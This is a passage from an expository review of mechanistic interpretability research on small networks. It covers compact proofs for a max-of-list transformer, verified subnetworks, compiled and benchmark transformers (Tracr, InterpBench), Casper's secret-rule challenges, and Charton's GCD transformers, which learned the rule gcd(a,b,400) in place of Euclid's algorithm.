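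Strategies that use more of the interpretation tend to give worse bounds because they also discard more of the network's computation. Within one kind of sub-cubic strategy, however, networks that fit the interpretation better got higher bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute the apparent evidence against the interpretation to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

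They tested this with strategies that replace the table of attention scores with its single main pattern. In the kind of strategy with the clearest trend, how much the main pattern exceeded the next one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds ($R^2=0.41$). On longer lists or with more possible values, the figure was between 22% and 42%. This supports the claim that faithful interpretations give better proofs, but the evidence comes from one architecture on one task, and this measure didn't account for most of the variation.

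Reducing the computation matters much more for long lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, around $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The accuracy estimated from samples was 99.5%, but that figure is not guaranteed.

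### Small errors with no known structure

The hardest obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. After they subtract the patterns they understand from a network's matrices, small numbers remain that look like random noise. When the network multiplies these matrices together, the errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof can't assume that they will.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Start with 100 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and pass them through three matrices of 100 rows and 100 columns, whose entries are all $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ in no particular pattern. Each output of the first matrix is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.1. About half are positive and half negative, so the sum typically has a size of about 1. The same happens at the second and third matrices. But someone who knows only the sizes of the numbers has to allow for all the signs agreeing:

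| | Typical size | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| After one matrix | 1 | 10 |
| After two matrices | 1 | 100 |
| After three matrices | 1 | 1,000 |

Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors cancel, but a compact proof is meant to avoid exactly this work.

The attention scores in the real networks come from a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns, the remaining error could change the difference between two scores in the same row by about 2. On this scale, before the network's fixed rescaling, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the error is too small to matter much. A bound that used only the largest amount by which each matrix can stretch a vector was 47, nearly seven times the effect of raising a number by one. A bound that takes even less computation, based on the sum of the squared entries of each matrix, was 2,670.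 That is about six times the difference in score between the numbers 0 and 63, so this bound can't rule out an error large enough to reverse any preference for large numbers.

Another method gave a much tighter bound with about as little computation as this last one, since the computation for both grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the bound was 97, while the true figure was less than 1.85. With a bound of 97, the largest number is certain to get more attention than a smaller one only if the smaller one is at least 14 lower. Only about 40% of lists have every smaller number at least that far below the largest. The average guarantee from strategies of this kind was 0.316, compared with 0.675 when the program multiplied some of the matrices. At this size, the method with less computation saved at most about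 half of the operations, but its advantage would grow with the number of possible values.

The networks represent 64 possible numbers with vectors of only 32 entries, and Gross and colleagues didn't fully understand how the networks copy all 64. They also didn't find a way to bound this part with little computation, so all their proofs still multiply out the copying matrices. They suspect that the two failures are connected.

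More interpretability research could close this second gap, but it might not help with the noise. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases, as later work on mechanistic estimates does.

### What the guarantee covers

A bound of 0.953 means the network returns the largest number for at least 95.3% of all possible lists, counting each list equally. The program certifies groups of lists, so it can also give a bound for other distributions, such as one where large numbers are more common. That bound may be much lower if the likely lists fall in groups that the program couldn't certify. The argument also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but haven't done so.

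The proof also depends on a written specification. The program compares the network's answer with the largest number in the list, which is easy to define. For a task such as writing a helpful reply, the program would have nothing definite to compare the answer with, however well researchers understood the network. The method can handle measures other than accuracy, but someone must first define them mathematically.

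A tight bound is evidence for an interpretation only if the proof is also short. Brute force gives the tightest bound without any interpretation, and the cubic proof's bound would be just as tight for many other attention patterns. The sub-cubic proof is better evidence because it gives a useful guarantee only if attention falls off steeply enough. But it doesn't rule out other interpretations that would lead to an equally short proof with an equally good bound. As with the permutation networks, a low bound doesn't refute an interpretation, and here noise could also cause a low bound.

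### Guarantees for parts of a network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use proof to search for small subnetworks that are guaranteed to behave like the full network. They need no written specification because they compare each subnetwork with the full network. If the full network misclassifies an image, a faithful subnetwork should give much the same wrong output.

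The method removes one part at a time and keeps the removal only if a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, can certify the result. The verifier treats the full network and the candidate subnetwork as one larger network with a shared input, and tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed tolerance for any input in a given region. Testing individual inputs can't establish this because the region contains infinitely many of them.

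But the regions are small. In the main experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each region consisted of three test images of the same digit and all versions of them in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. Within each region, the subnetwork's logit for the correct digit was guaranteed to stay within 2 of the full network's. The network had 10,479 parameters, and the search treated 31 neurons as removable parts. The other three networks, which classified photographs, recognised traffic signs and helped to steer a taxiing aircraft, had 72, 48 and 8 removable parts respectively. Each of these parts was a filter that scans the image for one pattern.

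Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which checks only the chosen images themselves. On MNIST, only 19.2% of the subnetworks from the usual method stayed within the tolerance throughout their region. For the other networks, the figure ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. The certified subnetworks all stay within the tolerance throughout their region by construction. On MNIST, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of less than a second.

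The certified subnetworks grew as the regions did. When each pixel could change by 0.05, they contained an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so the search had barely simplified the network. Such guarantees are currently informative only for inputs close to particular images, whereas Gross and colleagues' bounds cover every list the network could receive.

The usual method also sets all removed parts to zero, which may be a value they never take in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which requires the subnetwork to match the full network on the chosen images for any values of the removed parts that inputs in the region could produce. On MNIST, 58% of the subnetworks found by setting removed parts to zero met this condition.

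Neither guarantee identifies the algorithm a subnetwork uses or ensures that the subnetwork is unique. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, $a$ and $b$, and six parts whose outputs the network combines with XOR. The first part outputs $b$, the second and third output $a$, the fourth and fifth output $a$ XOR $b$, and the sixth always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the full network outputs $b$. A search that removes one part at a time drops the sixth and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. But the first part alone gives the right output on all four inputs by reading $b$ directly. The second and fourth together also give the right output, but they compute $b$ as $a$ XOR ($a$ XOR $b$), and neither of them can be left out.

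## Planted and hidden rules as a test of interpreters

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by comparing it with a known rule. They can build the rule into the network, so that its algorithm is known before anyone analyses it. They can also train a network on a rule and keep the rule secret from the investigators, but then the network may have learned something other than the intended rule.

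### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match a transformer's parts. Some operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does, and others select positions and average their values, as attention does.

One three-line program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. The first line marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", it works like this:

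| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Average of the marks | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of variables and lists the values each one can take. Each list is finite because the set of symbols and the input length are both finite. Tracr then replaces each operation with a ready-made block. In this program, the test for x becomes an MLP, and the selecting and averaging steps become a single attention head. Tracr arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, reserves separate entries in the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights.

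The resulting network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one the fraction. Selected positions have an attention score 100 higher than the others, so after exponentiation they share almost all the attention equally. Anyone who runs an interpretability tool on this network can check whether the tool finds the test for x in the MLP and the average in the attention head.

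The usual objection to testing tools on compiled networks is that their weights look nothing like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and internal values are zero, and that no two variables share the same entries. A tool might work only because of these properties. Lindner and colleagues accept this and advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

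They also tried to make the networks more natural by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer numbers. The program for counting x's still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was almost always right, but it no longer followed its program exactly. Its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network had used a separate entry for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. So even after this limited training, the original program was no longer a reliable description of what the network computed.

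### Training a network to keep its circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore train a transformer to implement a known algorithm, so that interpreters' findings can be checked against it. They start with a compiled network and an untrained transformer, and match each working part of the compiled network to a part of the transformer. During training, they perform interchange interventions, replacing the values in matched parts of both networks with values from a different input, and penalise the transformer if the networks' outputs differ.

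This allows the unassigned parts to affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$, and its output is the sum of three parts. The assigned part computes $3x+2$, and the two unassigned parts compute $x$ and $-x$. The unassigned parts cancel, so the network is always right, and swapping the assigned part's value gives the expected result. But swapping only one of the unassigned parts changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any such change, and trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both tests on every validation input. When they left out this penalty, the unassigned parts often affected the output.

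InterpBench contains 86 transformers made this way. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Gupta and colleagues plot one example whose weights have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, on compiled, InterpBench and ordinary networks, and replaced the parts it rejected with averages. The InterpBench networks' accuracy then followed the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

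This answers much of the objection about unrealistic weights, but the key is less complete than Tracr's. It specifies which attention head or MLP holds which variable, but not how that part computes it. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of swapping or averaging their values, some parts outside the circuits affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The networks are also very small, and each does only one task.

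The training may also have favoured some of the tools under test. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and a method called subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better ($p\approx0.0004$). But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these networks were very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training to perfect scores caused this. If so, subnetwork probing might do better on ordinary networks. Another gradient-based method, which averages over several steps, did about as well as ACDC.

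### An image network with a secret rule

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper reviews two public challenges he set in February 2023. In each, investigators could examine a trained network but didn't know the rule behind its labels. The first network sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes and got 95.58% of the test images right. Casper's hints included a picture of a handwritten 1 and a statement that the rule was simple.

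In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) started with a layer of 200 neurons just before the output. They plotted the images along the two directions in which the neurons' values varied most. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then generated an image that strongly activates each neuron, and many of these looked like a 1 or its photographic negative. The hint picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other.

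After some trial and error, they arrived at the score

$$s=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\text{image}\times\left(\text{hint}-\tfrac12\right).$$

An image belongs to class 0 if $s$ is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. Brightness runs from 0 to 255 in the image and from 0 to 1 in the hint, so ink inside the hint's stroke raises $s$ and ink outside it lowers $s$. Class 0 contains images with a moderate surplus of ink outside the stroke, equal to about 61 to 136 fully bright pixels.

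This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. If it is the rule Casper used, most of the disagreements should be the network's mistakes, and the 3.8% disagreement rate is close to the network's test error of 4.4%. Casper confirmed that the rule was correct.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism, in which 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. Setting neurons to zero gave misleading results, because the detectors for the negative have a baseline below zero and zeroing them pushed nearly every image into class 1. When they set neurons to their lowest values instead, the results matched their account. Switching off the detectors for the negative reduced accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative and had almost no effect on images resembling the 1. In the strictest test, they replaced the values of all 200 neurons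 with values from other images that should be equivalent under their account. The network kept 93% to 94% of its labels.

This is strong evidence for both the rule and the mechanism. But the hint made the challenge much easier, because the picture Casper supplied was the template used in the rule.

### A transformer that did not learn its rule

The second challenge was a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of all pairs, and it got about 97% of the others right. The secret rule, which *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reproduces, computes a score $z$ in four steps:

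- Round $x^{1.5}$ down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5.
- Add 3 if $x^2<200\sqrt y$.
- Subtract 2 if $y^2<600\sqrt x$.
- Add 5.5 if $z$ is now below −3 and $y<133-x$.

The label is 1 if $z$ is at least 0. Because of the remainder, neighbouring values of $x$ can produce opposite labels. For $x=100$, $x^{1.5}$ is exactly 1,000, the remainder is 0, and the label is 0 for every $y$. For $x=101$, the remainder is 7, and the label is 1 for every $y$.

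Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this rule. In their second post under the same title, they explained how the network assigns labels and argued that recovering the rule would be intractable because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted this and marked the challenge "solved", with an asterisk. To him, the network seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones instead of developing a coherent algorithm.

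An investigator could not have recovered at least one part of the rule, the expression $x^{1.5}$, from the network alone. The transformer receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own embedding, so it can learn how each $x$ behaves without computing $x^{1.5}$. Any other expression that gives the same 113 remainders would have produced the same training data, and so the same network. At best, an investigator could extract a table of 113 values and guess a formula for it.

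The later post argues that the network does have a coherent algorithm. For any fixed $x$, the label changes at most twice as $y$ increases. For $x=30$, for example, it is 0 up to $y=20$ and 1 from there on. The post proposes that the network looks up the pattern for each $x$ and combines it with rough cut-off points for $y$. Four of the 1,024 neurons, each pushing all or part of a row towards one label, can reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers.

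Replacing all attention with its average left 92.9% of the answers unchanged, and restoring two of the eight heads raised this to 98.9%. $x$ could be recovered from the network's internal values with 100% accuracy, but $y$ with only 78%. This could explain why the network makes mistakes near the cut-offs but never when the label is the same for every $y$.

This evidence is weaker than that for the image network. The author hand-picked the four neurons, already knew the secret rule, and acknowledges that the mechanism may be wrong. The two accounts may also be compatible, since a network could look up the pattern for each $x$ and still find the cut-offs by interpolation.

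### Boolean formulas and public puzzles

A rule is easier to recover when the network's inputs correspond directly to the rule's variables. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not", as in "($x_3$ and $x_6$) or ($x_2$ and $x_4$)". They could read such formulas from the signs of the first layer's weights, without running the network on any input.

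The method works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1)$ is positive only if both inputs are 1. The network repeats this calculation on several neurons, with its own cut-off in place of the 1, so inputs that belong to the same "and" have positive weights on the same neurons. The repetition matters because different pairs share neurons. A neuron shared by both pairs in the example would also fire when only $x_3$ and $x_2$ are 1, but the other neurons for each pair would stay off.

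Adler and colleagues report full recovery for formulas of this kind without "not", and for a simple one-dimensional vision task. They also trained networks on formulas such as "($a$ or $b$) and ($c$ or $d$)". These networks learned an equivalent version, in which neurons detect when $a$ and $b$ are both false, or when $c$ and $d$ are both false. The formula recovered from the weights can therefore differ from the one used in training and still be correct. The approach requires enough neurons for the size of the formula. When a formula has too many parts, the network can no longer keep the patterns apart, and accuracy breaks down.

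Other puzzles reveal the task and hide only the method. *Max of List* (2026), from the interpretability research group Bau Lab, asked the public to explain two transformers that find the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy. One has a single attention layer and handles numbers from 0 to 9, so an obvious candidate is the method that Gross and colleagues found, attending to larger numbers and copying them. The other has two layers and receives numbers up to 99 as separate digits. Attending to the largest digit would fail, since 39 contains a 9 but is smaller than 41. The network must somehow combine each number's digits before comparing the numbers.

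Both networks were trained, so the organisers had no guaranteed answer key like the one Tracr provides. They asked for notebooks with plots and reasoning, and judging these requires the same tests as for any other trained network.

### Changing a network until the formula holds

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and limit how far training may depart from it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, did this for images of textures, such as fabric or land seen from above. Their network starts as an exact implementation of the scattering transform, a known method for measuring patterns in an image. It applies filters called wavelets, each responding to stripes of a certain width and direction. It then takes the absolute size of each response, may repeat both steps, and averages the result over an area. A trained final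 layer uses these averages to choose a class.

Zhang and colleagues then train the whole network, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its weights and their starting values. They prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that is roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt M$, where $R$ is the largest distance allowed and $M$ is the number of training images. Halving $R$ therefore gives about the same guarantee with a quarter of the images. In experiments on four image collections, their network was more accurate than the alternatives when training images were very scarce. On the collection least like textures, another network overtook it as the number of images grew.

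They claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" the original interpretation. Its filters still look like wavelets, which supports the claim. But the original method treats each colour channel separately, and training allows the network to mix them, so the learned algorithm can include a step the scattering transform lacks. A small distance between weights doesn't rule out such changes. Lindner and colleagues' sorting network shows that a network can keep its accuracy while changing how it stores a variable.

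*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) made larger changes to obtain a formal guarantee. The task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani first searched for a small circuit in a trained network the size of GPT-2. The best candidate, with 17 connections, got 511 of 512 new prompts right. On essentially the same task with square and curly closing brackets, the only circuit with no errors on the new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

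Somani then replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs that compute where to attend based on the symbols and their positions. After that, only the weights that carry information through these two heads could change. One of the heads proved unnecessary, leaving a circuit with three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the other replaced head, and from that head to the logits.

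Somani's verifier used exact arithmetic to check this circuit on 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. The circuit chose correctly every time, and removing any one connection made it fail on 640 prompts. Running the prompts would have established this too. The verifier also proved that the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01, which covers infinitely many cases. If $u$ and $v$ are the output weights for the right and wrong marks, changes of at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the right mark's lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|u_i-v_i|$. The choice therefore cannot change if $\epsilon$ is below the lead divided by that sum, a ratio that was at least 0.015 for every prompt. Unlike a compact proof, this method checks each prompt separately, so its results don't cover prompts outside the list. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample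 for one input outside the list.

The guarantee provides little information about how the original network closes quotations. Before the replacement, the network still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with both heads switched off, so it had another way to get most of them. With the whole circuit that Somani had initially selected switched off, it got only 710 right, close to the 640 expected from guessing. This is evidence that the circuit is important for the task in the original network, but not that its attention follows the programs, and Somani doesn't claim that it does.

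When Somani retrained the whole network around the programs, training extended the backup route to the remaining 24 prompts. The network eventually answered every prompt correctly even with both programs switched off. Freezing all the other weights prevented this. In the final network, switching off both programs again leaves exactly 1,256 answers correct.

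## The greatest common divisor, where the network learned another rule

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Euclid's algorithm, which dates from about 300 BC, finds it by repeated division. Divide the larger number by the smaller, then do the same with the smaller number and the remainder, and stop when the remainder is zero. For 210 and 135, the steps are:

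- 210 = 1 × 135 + 75
- 135 = 1 × 75 + 60
- 75 = 1 × 60 + 15
- 60 = 4 × 15 + 0

The greatest common divisor is 15, the first divisor to leave no remainder. The method works because each step leaves the common divisors unchanged. Any number that divides 210 and 135 also divides their difference, 75, and any number that divides 135 and 75 also divides their sum, 210. The remainders keep shrinking, so the loop must stop. The number of steps depends on the inputs but never exceeds 28 for numbers up to a million.

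In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to compute GCDs and found that they followed another short rule instead of this algorithm.

### The same numbers in different bases

Charton treated the task as translation from one sequence of symbols to another. Each number is a plus sign followed by its digits in a fixed base, and each possible digit is a separate symbol. In base 10, the pair 160 and 120 becomes "+ 1 6 0 + 1 2 0", and the correct output is "+ 4 0". In base 30, 160 is 5 × 30 + 10, so the same pair becomes "+ 5 10 + 4 0", and the output is "+ 1 10".

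Charton trained the networks on random pairs of numbers up to a million, using new pairs throughout training. He calls every 300,000 pairs an epoch. He measured accuracy on 100,000 random pairs. He also used a second test set, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, to count how many of these GCDs the network gets right.

| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs correct, out of 100 |
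|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |
| 997 | 997 | 61.3% | 1 |

Bases 30 and 31 give very different results, even though they are consecutive numbers. Network size hardly matters. In base 30, a network with about 300,000 parameters reached 93.3%, and one with 714 million reached 93.4%.

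### A rule that predicts the wrong answers

Charton then sorted the answers by the true GCD and found that nearly all pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. The answer is correct only if the GCD is on a certain list, which depends on the base. Otherwise, the network gives the largest number on the list that divides the true GCD.

For base 10, the list up to 100 is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and only 1 and 2 are on the list, so the rule predicts 2. The divisors of 15 are 1, 3, 5 and 15, and the largest on the list is 5, so the rule predicts 5. Both predictions and the others here match the answers Charton reports.

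| True GCD | Its divisors on the list | Predicted answer | Network's usual answer | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 15 | 1, 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 16 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The numbers on the list are exactly the divisors of 400 up to 100. For pairs with a GCD of at most 100, the whole rule therefore fits in one line:

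$$\text{answer}(a,b)=\gcd(a,b,400).$$

For each of the hundred GCDs, at least 99.7% of the network's answers match this formula. The specification is the same expression without the 400.

### Why the last digits matter

In base 10, every digit except the last stands for a multiple of 10. Since 2 and 5 divide 10, the last digit shows whether they divide the whole number. In the same way, the last two digits determine divisibility by 4 and 25, and the last four determine divisibility by 16. For 210 and 135, the last digits show that 5 divides both numbers and 2 doesn't divide 135, and the last two digits rule out 25. The network therefore outputs 5 instead of the correct answer, 15.

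In base 10, the last digits of a number don't show whether 3 divides it, because divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. In base 30, the last digit is enough, since 3 divides 30. In base 31, the last digits show only whether 31 or one of its powers divides the number, and the network predicts only two GCDs correctly, 1 and 31.

The order of learning also fits this explanation. In base 30, the network first learned the products of one number from each of the sets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}. It added 25 around epoch 50, 8 around epoch 220 and 27 around epoch 660. The last two require three digits, and the others at most two. But large GCDs are rare in the training data, which also slows learning. When Charton drew 5% of the training pairs from a set in which all GCDs were equally common, the network reached the same 27 correct GCDs by epoch 175.

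The base can also affect how much training data a network needs. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve even numbers and turn an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. They needed only about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8. In base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit, while in base 8 a carry can travel through several digits. With enough data, however, the transformers reached full accuracy in every base she tested.

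### Small primes learned late

In larger bases, some networks later learned primes that don't divide the base. By epoch 84, one network in base 1000 correctly predicted the same 13 GCDs as the base-10 network, and then its training loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193. By epoch 220, it correctly predicted 22 GCDs, the original 13 and nine multiples of 3.

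The formula is now $\gcd(a,b,1200)$. The network's answers are correct for pairs whose greatest common divisor is 6 or 15, and its answer for those with 21 changes from 1 to 3. Each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs in two, according to whether it divides both numbers, so Charton compares the process to a sieve.

The delay makes sense if divisibility by 3 is harder to detect. Numbers below a million have at most two digits in base 1000, and 3 divides such a number exactly when it divides the sum of those digits. The network therefore has to do something equivalent to adding the digits modulo 3, while for 2 and 5 it only needs the last digit. How the network detects divisibility by 3 is unknown.

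Charton describes these late jumps as related to grokking, although his networks had no fixed training set to memorise first.

### How a skewed test hides the difference

Two random numbers have GCD $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is about 61% for $k=1$, 15% for $k=2$ and 7% for $k=3$. A network that always answers 1 is therefore right on about 61% of random pairs. This is how the base-997 network reaches 61.3% accuracy even though 1 is the only GCD it predicts correctly.

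For base 10, the probabilities of the 13 correct GCDs sum to 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical value of 88.6%, but its formula for combining two primes is wrong. Including multiples of 3 raises the sum to about 94%. *Int2Int* (2025), a guide to Charton's public code, shows a network with 84.6% accuracy that gets GCDs of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 right.

A test on random pairs could make the base-420 network look almost correct, at 96.8%, although it fails on 62 of the first hundred GCDs. A short rule can predict a network's answers without being the intended rule. For example, anyone can check $\gcd(a,b,400)$ against each of the base-10 network's outputs, and a closer fit is stronger evidence that the network doesn't compute the GCD. Language models that add ordinary numbers seem to use many partial rules, so their errors are harder to summarise.

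*A Tale of Tails* (2024) trained new networks on such networks' answers, including the wrong ones. This in effect trained them to follow the faulty rule, and even with longer training they never learned to predict any GCD that the original networks could not.

On other number problems, too, a network can exceed the base rate without doing the intended computation. The Möbius function $\mu(n)$ is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$. Otherwise it is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether $n$ has an even or odd number of prime factors. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained transformers like Charton's on this function. According to *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), the transformers could predict to some extent whether $\mu(n)$ is zero from the remainders of $n$ modulo small primes, but they barely beat guessing on $\mu(n)$ itself. Checking whether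 $n$ is even partly solves the first task, because about 81% of odd numbers have no square divisor larger than 1, compared with only 41% of even numbers.

### Changing the training data

Charton also tried training pairs in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit numbers. This raised the number of correct GCDs in base 10 from 13 to 48. When he also made large GCDs more common, the best networks got 91 right. They still followed the same kind of rule, but with a longer list of divisors.

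Repeating examples helped too. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained networks in base 1000 on about a billion examples. The networks averaged 27 correct GCDs when every example was new, and 62 when 25 million examples were repeated about 42 times each. Charton and Kempe report the number of correct GCDs because they consider accuracy on random pairs too optimistic.

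When all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, accuracy on random pairs in base 10 fell from 81% to 6% within one epoch, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at 14. The network still gave the same answer to all pairs in a group, but that answer kept changing during training.

| True GCD | Answer at epoch 266 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 1 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
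| 2, 6, 14 or 18 | 2 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 5 or 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

The network could detect that 2 divided both numbers and that 4 and 5 didn't, but it couldn't distinguish GCDs of 2, 6 and 14. With ordinary training data, 2 is the best guess because it is the most common GCD in this group. With balanced data, no GCD in the group is a better guess than another. Unlike Euclid's algorithm, the network's rule of giving the largest divisor it can detect therefore depends partly on how common each GCD is in training.

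A base-1000 network trained on balanced data eventually got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Even if it had made no other mistakes, it would have been right on about 60% of random pairs, slightly fewer than a network that always answers 1.

### From outputs to the inside of the network

Charton inferred his rules from inputs and outputs alone, and argues that such experiments reveal the algorithm. The effect of the base is good evidence that the networks use the last digits, but it doesn't show how. A network could test each number separately and compare the results, or it could recognise combinations of last digits from both numbers at once, and the answers would be the same. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) nevertheless cites Charton's paper as showing that transformers compute the GCD by identifying prime factors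 of the base from the last digits, which presents an inference from behaviour as an established mechanism.

Errors can sometimes reveal more. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even $n$ with $n/2$ and an odd $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$. Their networks had to take an odd number, apply the second rule until the result is even, and then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. If the first loop runs $k$ times and the second $k'$ times, the result is

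$$\frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 7, $k=3$ and $k'=1$. In over 90% of their errors, the networks gave the result of this formula with the wrong loop lengths. A network in base 11 was right on 37% of numbers, and nearly all of these had binary forms ending in 001 or 1011, which correspond to particular loop lengths. Networks in other bases learned such groups in the same order, whereas the groups in the GCD task depend on the base. These errors are strong evidence that the networks learned the formula for some loop lengths, but Charton and Narayanan don't identify the parts of the networks that compute it.

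Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how a network trained on GCDs computes them internally. The closest work is *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), in which Africa, Kapoor and Sorg trained a similar transformer to compute $a^b$ modulo $c$. Its accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped to 100% at the same time, which suggests that it had learned something these multiples of 23 share. But when they plotted the embeddings by parity, prime factors and other properties, they found little clear structure. They also found that attention heads in the final layer were enough for full performance, but this was on ordinary exponentiation, without a modulus.

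A network's internal computation is easier to know when someone writes its weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a GCD transformer with programmed weights. Its first attention layer has six heads. Each head reads one digit and multiplies it by 100, 10 or 1, so the network works with the values of both three-digit numbers. A network that follows Charton's base-10 rule could ignore most of the digits when the numbers are long.

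A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the input from weighted sums of a network's internal values. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes could read remainders that depend only on the last digits as accurately from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Probing a trained GCD network for divisibility by 5 in base 10 would therefore show little about what it learned in training. Divisibility by 3 would be a better test, because it requires combining digits.

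A network may learn to represent a property without using it to compute its answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that finds a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base. The closed form for this task divides the number by the right power of the base, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by the base. Probes could read the intermediate values of this calculation from the network, but the pathway to the output identified by causal tests did not carry them. For a GCD network, an interchange intervention on the values that seem to encode divisibility by 5 could show whether the answer depends on them.

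## Linear regression from examples, a closed-form answer reached by disputed steps

Charton's networks followed a short rule that wasn't the intended one. Transformers trained on linear regression do give nearly the intended answer, but researchers disagree about how they compute it.

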